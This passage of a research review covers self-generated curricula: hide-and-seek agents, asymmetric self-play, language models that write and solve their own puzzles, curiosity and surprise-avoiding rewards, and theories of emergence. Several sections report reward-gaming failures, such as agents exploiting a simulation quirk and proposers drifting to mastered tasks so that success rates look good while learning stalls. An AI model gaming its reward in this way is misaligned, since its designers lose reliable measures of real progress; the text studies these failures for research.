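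Baker and colleagues nevertheless supplied the objects, the ability to lock them and the preparation time, without which there could be no forts. During training, a network that estimated future rewards also received the whole scene as input, including what was hidden from the agents. Without this help, the agents did not get past ramp use with the same amount of computation. Variety also affected how many stages appeared. With random walls, all six appeared even when each team had one member and there were always seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, only four appeared, and only two if the teams also had one member each.

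Baker and colleagues also made some strategies possible by accident. They had expected ramp defense to be the last stage, but box surfing became possible because the simulation lets an agent push itself along even while standing on a box it is holding. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected large forts around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

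For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents in the same kind of world with a reward for reaching rarely visited states. When the program counted only the positions of boxes, the agents moved boxes a lot. When it counted everything the agents could observe, they moved boxes much less, because there were many other ways to reach a new state. Random Network Distillation did slightly better in this setting. Baker and colleagues conclude that competition needs less guidance about which features matter, though they did not test a reward for learning progress.

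The skills learned in hide-and-seek transferred only modestly to other tasks. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five tasks with the same kinds of objects. In three of them, such as locking boxes in a required order, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both agents trained from scratch and agents trained on novelty. They learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, despite their practice with forts. Agents taken from the first stage of hide-and-seek were by far the best at keeping track of hidden objects. The agents lost this ability in later stages, so an autocurriculum can produce a sequence of skills without preserving all of them.

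The sequence also appears to end, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the game has a limited set of strategies and is unlikely to produce a seventh stage without changes. An opponent can keep a fixed world interesting for hundreds of millions of episodes, but only by finding uses for what is already in it.

### One player sets a task for the other

In hide-and-seek, each team makes the game harder for the other simply by trying to win. Asymmetric self-play makes setting tasks one player's job. In the method of Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, a player called Alice acts for a while and then stops. A second player, Bob, has to reach the same result from the same starting point or, in another version, undo what Alice did. Bob gets more reward for finishing faster. Leaving out a constant factor, the other reward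 is

Alice's reward = the larger of 0 and (Bob's steps − Alice's steps)

Suppose Alice opens a door in 5 steps and Bob needs 20. Alice's reward is the difference, 15. With practice, Bob also gets down to 5 steps, the reward falls to 0, and training pushes Alice towards another task. The reward is highest for tasks that are quick for Alice and slow for Bob, which favors the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do. Alice also has to do each task before Bob repeats it, which is some evidence that the task is possible.

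This does not prevent Alice from being rewarded for noise. If pressing a button shows one of 30 pictures at random, Alice needs one press to produce a picture, while Bob needs 30 presses on average to get the same one. Alice could collect an average reward of about 29, and practice would not make Bob faster.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues show that in simple environments, players that maximize these rewards perfectly can get from any reachable state to any other as efficiently as possible. In a task from the strategy game StarCraft, the method greatly sped up learning to produce soldiers and eventually outperformed a reward for novelty. But that comparison counts only attempts at the task itself, not the practice games between Alice and Bob.

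### One round of Absolute Zero

A language model can play both parts, because a problem and its answer are both text. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write short programming puzzles and then learn from solving them. One round works like this:

1. The prompt names a type of puzzle, shows the model a few of its earlier ones and asks for something different. Suppose the model writes a program that sorts a list and returns the second number, together with the list 7, 2, 9.
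2. Python runs the program and gets 7, which becomes the correct answer. If the program crashes, the model gets a penalty for the proposal.
3. The same model now acts as the solver. It sees the program and the list, but not the answer, and tries several times to work out the result.
4. Python compares each attempt with the correct answer.
5. Training adjusts the model using its rewards for proposing and for solving.

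In other puzzles, the solver must find an input that produces a given output or write a program that fits several examples. None of the checks depend on the model's own assessment of its answer.

Ideally, the proposer's reward would be how much the solver improves by practicing on the puzzle. Measuring this for every puzzle would be expensive, so Zhao and colleagues use the solver's success rate instead:

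proposer reward = 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − success rate

R-Zero, another 2025 system, trains a separate challenger and solver that start as copies of the same model. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give its reward as

challenger reward = 1 − 2 × |success rate − ½| − penalty for repeated questions

With eight attempts and no repetition, the two formulas give:

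| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give zero reward for puzzles that the solver always or never gets right. Zhao and colleagues' reward is highest for puzzles that the solver rarely solves, although they describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. R-Zero's reward is highest for puzzles that the solver gets right half the time.

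The extremes are unhelpful because of how the solver learns. A common training method scores each attempt by comparing it with the others at the same problem:

adjusted score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0, four successes in eight attempts give adjusted scores of +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. With a single success, the right answer gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If all eight attempts have the same result, the solver learns nothing from the problem. A reward for the largest error would therefore fail here, because it would favor problems the solver never gets right.

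Zhao and colleagues report that practice on these puzzles improved mathematics as well as programming. Average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 points for a version specialized in code. Among code-specialized models, the overall gain increased with size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 points with 14 billion.

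### Steering the proposer towards hard problems

A puzzle can be at the right difficulty and still not be worth solving. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the proposer real problems to work towards. These targets are the 146 problems, out of 601 from programming contests, that no saved version of the baseline models solved in 100 attempts. For each target, the proposer writes an easier version, called a lemma. It then writes a harder version of the lemma, called a lift, without seeing the target again.

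In one example, the target is to find how far a man in iron armor can walk on a grid where magnets stop him. The lemma is to find the largest connected open area in a maze. The lift is the same maze problem with diagonal connections also allowed.

Jana and colleagues accept a lemma if the solver succeeds in 30 to 70 percent of attempts, and a lift if it succeeds in 10 to 50 percent. Within those ranges, with p as the success rate, the proposer's rewards are

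lemma reward = [4p(1 − p)]⁵

lift reward = 10p × [(1 − p) / 0.9]⁹

The lemma reward peaks at a success rate of 50 percent, and the lift reward peaks at 10 percent. The program also rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones.

On 216 newer problems, the GASP model solved 33.7 percent in at least one of 20 attempts, compared with 31.2 percent for the published Absolute Zero model and 29.7 percent for the model both started from. GASP's advantage over Absolute Zero is five or six problems. Jana and colleagues averaged three training runs but compared them with a single Absolute Zero run. They also chose the best saved version of each GASP model using the same 216 problems, so all the scores may be a little high. Ordinary training on the real contest problems gave 33.1 percent, and combining it with GASP gave 34.5 percent.

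Across the three runs, the GASP models solved 11 of the 146 targets at least once, although a model that solved a target at one point in training often failed it at the next. The baselines necessarily solved none, because Jana and colleagues had removed every problem those baselines could solve. They also report that ordinary training on the targets alone solved none of them.

Their tests of individual parts are more informative about order:

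| Version | Solved within 20 attempts | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete GASP | 33.7% | 11 |
| Difficulty varied only through the algorithm | 33.5% | 4 |
| One step, hard problems only | 33.4% | 2 |
| No check for similar proposals | 33.0% | |
| One step, medium problems only | 32.4% | |

Leaving out the easier lemma hardly changed the score on the new problems but reduced the number of solved targets from 11 to 2. Going from easy to hard may therefore matter mainly for problems that the model cannot otherwise solve, though 2 and 11 are small numbers. Without the similarity check, results varied much more between runs, and Jana and colleagues found that the proposals in some runs had become too alike.

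### How hard the proposed problems are

Few of these experiments report the difficulty of every task the proposer wrote. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does so for a model that writes optimization problems, such as assigning delivery routes to maximize profit. The proposer writes each problem as a story, as a set of equations and as a program. Optimization software then computes the best possible value from the equations. The solver receives only the story and has to recover the equations and the answer.

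The proposer's reward does not depend on the success rate. It is

proposer reward = validity × correctness of the program × structure

where the structure score measures, for example, how many variables the problem has and how many constraints share them. The targets for this score come from problems that the solver currently gets right more than a quarter and up to three quarters of the time. The success rate therefore affects the reward only indirectly, but it decides which problems the solver trains on.

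Over 15 rounds, the solver tried every verified problem eight times. It failed all eight attempts on 55.7 percent of the problems, succeeded one to six times on 32.3 percent, and succeeded seven or eight times on 12.0 percent. The program discards problems with zero or eight successes, so it excluded more than half of the verified problems from the solver's training.

Some of the unsolved problems were probably too hard, but others may have been impossible. The software checks the equations and the program, but not whether the story describes them correctly. If the story leaves out a cost, nobody can recover the right answer from it. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to use software tools in a similar way. It gives no difficulty reward when every attempt fails, because such tasks are likely to be ambiguous or unsolvable.

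Despite so much waste, average accuracy across six test collections rose from 56.2 to 81.6 percent. When Jiang and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, average accuracy reached 75.1 percent, so training the proposer helped, but most of the gain did not depend on it. Their examples suggest that the problems did not keep growing. Of the four selected examples, one from the start of training has 2 variables and 4 constraints, one from round 4 has 9 and 15, and one from round 14 has 9 and 10. Four examples cannot establish a trend, and the round 14 problem may be harder in ways that these counts miss.

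### When the reward stops tracking learning

Yu, Liang and colleagues write that systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero often stop improving early and sometimes get worse, even though a task-setter that adapts should keep the learner from running out of surprises.

One reason is loss of variety. A reward based on success rate is calculated for each problem separately, so ten near-copies of a suitable problem can all score well. Language models also tend to repeat themselves when they have little guidance. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked each model for 1,000 tasks and calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. Without examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. Prompts that drew on a whole set of human-written tasks raised the score to 29.1. Acikgoz and colleagues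 address the same problem by specifying the subject and the number of tools for each new task. R-Zero's penalty for repetition and GASP's similarity check are also meant to increase variety.

Proposers can also drift towards familiar kinds of task. Absolute Zero's rewards show one way this could happen. Suppose the model can reliably write a familiar kind of puzzle that the solver gets right six times out of eight, for a reward of 0.25. A more ambitious puzzle would earn 0.875 when its program runs, but half the time it doesn't, for a penalty of −1. The ambitious puzzle's reward then averages about −0.06, so training favors the familiar one even though the solver would learn more from the ambitious one.

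Yu, Mou and colleagues describe proposers that drift back to material the solver has mastered, so that success rates look good while progress slows. Their measurements come from a related method, in which models train repeatedly on answers they have labeled themselves. A small mathematics model improved from 37.1 to 40.3 points in three rounds and a larger one from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds helped little or made the models worse. They attribute this to errors accumulating in the labels, so the results are only indirect evidence of drift.

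When no program can determine the right answer, the most serious weakness is checking answers. R-Zero takes the solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose a question is ambiguous, and four of the solver's eight attempts give the same answer while the others vary. The success rate is then one half, so the challenger gets the maximum reward. The solver learns to give that answer more often, whether or not it is right.

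Another model can be an unreliable judge. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which the worse answer had a superficial advantage, such as greater length or a more confident tone. Without detailed criteria, the judges' average accuracy was between 36 and 54 percent, about what guessing would give. Detailed written criteria raised it to between 64 and 84 percent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe that systems improve themselves most where checking is most reliable, as with formal proofs and running code.

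A small amount of outside data can counter some of this. Yu, Liang and colleagues gave R-Zero's challenger up to five human-written examples at a time, and trained the solver on human questions as well as generated ones. With about 11,600 human examples, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 percent on nine tests, against 53.7 percent for R-Zero and 49.9 percent before either kind of training.

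All of these failures resemble noise fixation in that the reward stays high where there is little to learn. Randomness is easy to exclude when a computer does the checking, and both Absolute Zero and GASP reject programs that give different results when run again. Ambiguous questions are harder to detect and, unlike a noisy television, can also mislead a reward for learning progress. With majority voting, the solver's answers become more consistent with practice, which looks like progress by any measure the system can compute for itself. Only a test with independently known answers would show that the solver had learned to give the same wrong answers more consistently.

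## What designers fix when they do not fix the order

The designers of hide-and-seek and of the puzzle-writing models wrote the rewards, the rules and the checks, and left the order of the challenges to training. Sahni and Isbell did much the same in the gridworld, and they write that their curriculum "emerges naturally and is not pre-programmed".

Calling the order "emergent" can mean that nobody wrote it down, that nobody could easily have predicted it, or that it persists when details of the set-up change. An order can be emergent in some of these senses but not others. Rain fills a shallow puddle before a deep one, and although nobody wrote that order down, anyone could predict it and it holds in most streets. Nobody wrote down the order of a shuffled deck of cards either, but nobody could predict it, and the next shuffle changes it.

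### Prediction only by simulation

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave unpredictability a precise meaning. The definition applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule for how those parts change over time. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulating the system step by step.

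Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A two-by-two block of living cells never changes, as anyone can work out from the rule. The R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, grows irregularly and produces small moving patterns for 1,103 steps before it settles. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the pattern.

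The definition concerns which derivations exist, not what people know. Even a much faster calculator would have to go through the steps. Bedau concedes that there is generally no proof that a shortcut doesn't exist, so claims of weak emergence usually rest on empirical evidence.

By this definition, the iteration at which the window left the walls is probably weakly emergent, because it depends on a long history of glimpses and adjustments and nobody has a formula for it. But most details of how a neural network trains are probably weakly emergent too. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is common and often uninteresting, and that even a knife's ability to slice bread might qualify.

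In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain also requires the large-scale states to be compressible, so that a short description can replace a long record. "Walls, agent, goal, enemies" summarizes about 20,000 iterations in four words, so the order of the stages fits this condition better than the exact switching times do.

The order is also easier to predict than the switching times. The walls are the largest objects, so one could have expected an error-seeking agent to start with them. It would have been much harder to predict that the agent itself would come before the enemies.

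In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère call a behavior emergent only if it surprises an observer who fully knows the design, and they ask how easily that observer can explain the surprise away. One of their examples is a robot with two simple behaviors, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, that ends up traveling alongside walls. It fails the test because an observer who knows both behaviors can readily deduce the result. The window's early attraction to walls would probably fail too.

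Whether a system counts as emergent can change as observers learn more. Simulated flocks of birds were a clear case of emergence in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues suggest that they may no longer pass their test because the technique has become familiar. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, leaves out accounts based on surprise because they are subjective. Ronald and colleagues discuss having researchers document their expectations before running the system, which would make the test less subjective. Sahni and Isbell don't report doing this, so it is hard to tell how surprising their sequence was.

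### Whether the order would survive a change

A pattern that is hard to predict may also be fragile. If you remove a certain cell from the R pentomino, the remaining four become a ring of six after two steps, and the ring never changes.

Other patterns return after a disturbance. Bedau describes a simulated population, based on a model by Norman Packard, in which agents inherit rules for finding resources and a mutation rate that sets how often those rules change between parent and child. In a typical run, the average mutation rate fell until most rates were between roughly 0.001 and 0.01. In another run, the researchers scrambled every agent's rules at step 333,333. The population's resource gathering became much worse and its mutation rate rose sharply, but both eventually returned to their earlier levels. The researchers regularly saw this recovery when they repeated the disturbance.

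A similar test in the gridworld would reset part of the memory late in training and check whether the window goes through the same stages again. A simpler test would change the random seed, the board size or the number of enemies. Sahni and Isbell report no such test of the order. For comparison, the robot on the play mat showed its full sequence in only about a third of simulated runs.

The walls-to-enemies result therefore supports the claim that nobody wrote the order down. It partly supports the claim that the order was hard to predict, and it is no evidence that the order is robust.

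### Seven choices in the gridworld

Sahni and Isbell did not write down the order, but they did decide most of what it depends on. At least seven of their choices could have affected it:

| Choice | How it could move a stage |
|---|---|
| Objects and their sizes | Short, scattered walls would produce less error per glimpse, so the window might start with something else. |
| The enemies' fixed rules | Enemies that turned at random would stay unpredictable, so the window might never leave them. |
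| Encoding | Drawing the walls in faint gray would make each missed wall square count for less, which could move the walls to the end. |
| Window size | A window of one square could never contain several wall squares at once, so the walls would lose much of their early advantage. |
| The agent's action as an input | Without it, the memory could not learn to predict a randomly moving agent, and the agent's stage might never end. |
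| Error measure | Giving less weight to large misses could bring forward an object whose position the memory knows only roughly. |
| Bonus for varied looking | A much larger bonus would spread glimpses over the whole board and blur the stages together. |

Even a seemingly technical choice, such as the encoding, can change how much reward each kind of object brings. The gridworld is encoded in layers of ones and zeros, so a completely missed square earns the glimpse agent 0.5 whatever it holds. Suppose the board were instead a single grayscale image with a black background, walls at a brightness of 0.2 and enemies at 1. A missed wall square would earn ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, so a window with three of them would earn 0.06, while a window with a single missed enemy would still earn 0.5. In PhysEnv, the system receives color images, so the objects' colors presumably affect the reward in the same way.

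Changing the error measure can reverse a preference between two windows even if the forecasts stay the same. Suppose one window covers the four squares that the agent might have moved to, with a forecast of 0.25 for each. A second window covers an enemy that the memory has missed completely. With squared errors, the reward is 0.375 for the first window and 0.5 for the second. With absolute errors, the reward for the first window rises to ½ × (0.75 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.75 and the second stays at 0.5, so the preference switches to the first window.

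Nothing suggests that Sahni and Isbell made these choices to produce a particular order. For example, they added the agent's action because the memory has to reflect the effects of the agent's moves. They replaced the objective once, when they tried the variational method, but they published no breakdown by object for that version. In the playroom, agents that looked only a few steps ahead never learned to gather two objects, which is the clearest evidence that a design choice can determine whether a stage occurs.

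### Twenty-four rewards and three kinds of world model

Keller and colleagues varied the reward and the world model much more systematically. Their 24 rewards belong to three families:

- Nine curiosity rewards are based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress.
- Four entropy rewards favor states unlike those the agent has already visited.
- Eleven competency rewards favor behavior with reliably different outcomes. One of them, for example, gives the agent one of 50 skill labels and rewards it when a second network can tell from the resulting states which label it had.

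They combined these rewards with three ways of learning a representation, the compressed internal state in which the world model makes its predictions. One model learned to reconstruct the current observation, another to predict a compressed version of the next observation, and the third to match a compressed version of the current one. The researchers blocked the reward from influencing the world model directly, so it could do so only through the experience the agent collected. They then trained policies for particular tasks inside the finished world model and tested them before the agent had practiced those tasks outside the model.

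Curiosity did best overall. Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 rewards in six settings, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. They then averaged the ranks of each family's four best rewards, using the world model that suited them most. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. The method is somewhat unfair to entropy, which had only four rewards and so couldn't drop its weaker ones. But competency came last even with eleven to choose from.

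The results varied widely between environments. In 25 tasks of controlling simulated bodies, many rewards led to policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, the best reward led to only 51 percent of the task-trained agent's score. Simple prediction error did very well in Craftax, although more elaborate curiosity rewards had led in the body-control tasks. Many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration in the body-control tasks brought no benefit in Craftax.

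The best world model also depended on the reward and the type of observation. In Craftax, the curiosity and entropy rewards did best with the model that redraws observations, while the competency rewards did better with either of the other two. For a simulated walker that received readings from its own joints, the model that matches the current compressed observation could transfer well to new tasks. When the walker received camera images, the redrawing model worked particularly well with curiosity and entropy.

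Even closely related rewards could have very different effects. Two of the entropy rewards favor states that are far from their nearest neighbors among stored experiences, but they measure distance using differently learned features. Keller and colleagues measured how much each reward helped an agent that later practiced a task, compared with starting from scratch. Averaged over nine settings, the gain was 25.8 percent of a task-trained agent's score for Proto-RL and −1.7 percent for a variant of APT. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the features may not explain the whole gap. More elaborate features did not always help. Simple prediction error gained 17.7 percent, while the version by Pathak and colleagues, which measures error in features related to the agent's actions, gained 12.8 percent.

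A good combination can greatly reduce how much an agent needs to practice with a task's reward. An agent that had first explored Craftax with Never Give Up and the redrawing model scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice with the reward. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and would have needed about 3.1 million to catch up. This comparison doesn't count the first agent's five million steps of exploration.

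All these scores measure how well an agent performs later tasks. They show that the reward and the representation affect what an agent gains from exploring. Keller and colleagues did not track what each agent concentrated on first, so they do not show that either the reward or the representation can change the order of the stages.

### A reward for avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned the usual reward around and trained agents to avoid surprise. During each episode, a simple statistical model learns which states the agent has been in, and the reward is

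reward = log (probability of the current state under this model)

Surprise here means that a state is unusual compared with the rest of the episode, not that a world model failed to predict it. Suppose one square of a Tetris board has held a block 10 percent of the time. If the square is empty at the next step, it contributes log 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward. If it holds a block, it contributes log 0.1 = −2.30.

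New blocks keep falling in Tetris, so an agent has to clear rows to keep the board familiar. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-avoiding agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained with a penalty for losing. Two novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse. In scenes from Doom, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge fireballs. When controlling a simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff, it learned to brace itself at the edge, while the novelty-seekers learned to jump off.

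Berseth and colleagues picked worlds that keep changing whatever the agent does, because in a static world an agent could earn the same reward by staying where it was. To check how suitable a world was, they compared the entropy of the states that different agents visited. In Tetris, the surprise-avoiding agent had much lower entropy than an agent that acted at random, while a novelty-seeking agent had about the same entropy as the random one. In the Atari game Berzerk, the novelty-seeking agent had much higher entropy than the random agent, and avoiding surprise made little difference. Berseth and colleagues therefore expect their method to do poorly in most Atari games.

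Avoiding surprise can also require exploration. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed in every episode. When it was rewarded only for avoiding surprise, it did not explore enough to find the room. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states led it to learn to search for the doors, which brought more surprise at first but much less later.

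Berseth and colleagues also found that a designer can set a goal through the agent's initial expectations, without changing the reward formula. Before a game of Tetris, they filled the agent's statistical model with examples of a board they wanted to see, such as a checkerboard. The agent then treated similar boards as familiar and arranged its blocks to resemble the pattern.

### Less design, or design in another place

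Some researchers emphasize how much work a self-generated curriculum saves the designer. Sahni and Isbell did not have to choose among the 24 possible orders of four kinds of object. They used the same objective in two quite different worlds and argue that attention trained without a task can serve many tasks later. Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, suggests that agents might acquire complex skills without external supervision by avoiding surprise. Keller and colleagues consider curiosity a promising way for agents to build world models through their own interactions.

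Researchers in open-ended learning are more ambitious and aim to build systems that keep acquiring new abilities. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) describe the field's dominant idea as "stepping stones" and trace it to Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. In this view, an agent accumulates skills that make further discoveries possible, and complex solutions can appear without a fixed objective. This matters most when nobody knows the intermediate steps, so a designer can't put them in a syllabus.

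The opposing view is that designers still shape what the agent learns, but now through the objective and the environment. Some of the best support comes from the same researchers. Berseth and colleagues point out that one could design tasks by choosing what the agent observes, since this determines what will surprise it. Keller and colleagues conclude that researchers should design the reward and the representation together. In work on language models, GASP's designers steered the proposer by giving it real contest problems to work towards.

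Momennejad and Raileanu add that most open-ended systems learn to cope with variation within one environment or one family of generated games. An agent may reuse a skill in a similar situation, but it rarely breaks the skill into parts that would work somewhere quite different. Rewarding novelty alone can also make an agent fixate on noise, and they cite Hughes and colleagues, who argue that an open-ended system should aim for what is learnable as well as new. Their own proposal involves more design, since it is a training objective that encourages a model to build solutions from a small set of reusable operations. But they still expect self-generated curricula and self-play to keep extending that set once such an objective is in place.

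Both sides can agree that people choose the objective and the environment, so the practical question is how often they have to choose again. An objective that works unchanged in many worlds saves a designer much effort. If the designer has to make adjustments in every new world until the right behavior appears, as with the thresholds in the playroom, then the designer is still shaping the curriculum, only less directly. The evidence so far is mixed. Curiosity rewards did well across most of Keller and colleagues' settings, which suggests that an objective can carry over to new worlds, but the best combination of reward and world model varied between settings, which suggests that designers still have to adjust. Sahni and Isbell's objective worked in both of their worlds, but they published the order of the stages for only one.

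Researchers could measure this directly in the gridworld by changing the seven choices one at a time. Ten random seeds for each change and ten for the original set-up would take 80 training runs. They would write down the expected order for each version beforehand, then report how often each order occurred. Bedau describes a similar measurement in the Game of Life, which involves running many random starting grids and counting how many soon produce a small moving pattern. If walls came first and enemies last in nearly all the runs, designers could keep the curriculum without tuning most of these details. They would have to treat each of the seven choices as part of the curriculum's design if the order kept changing.
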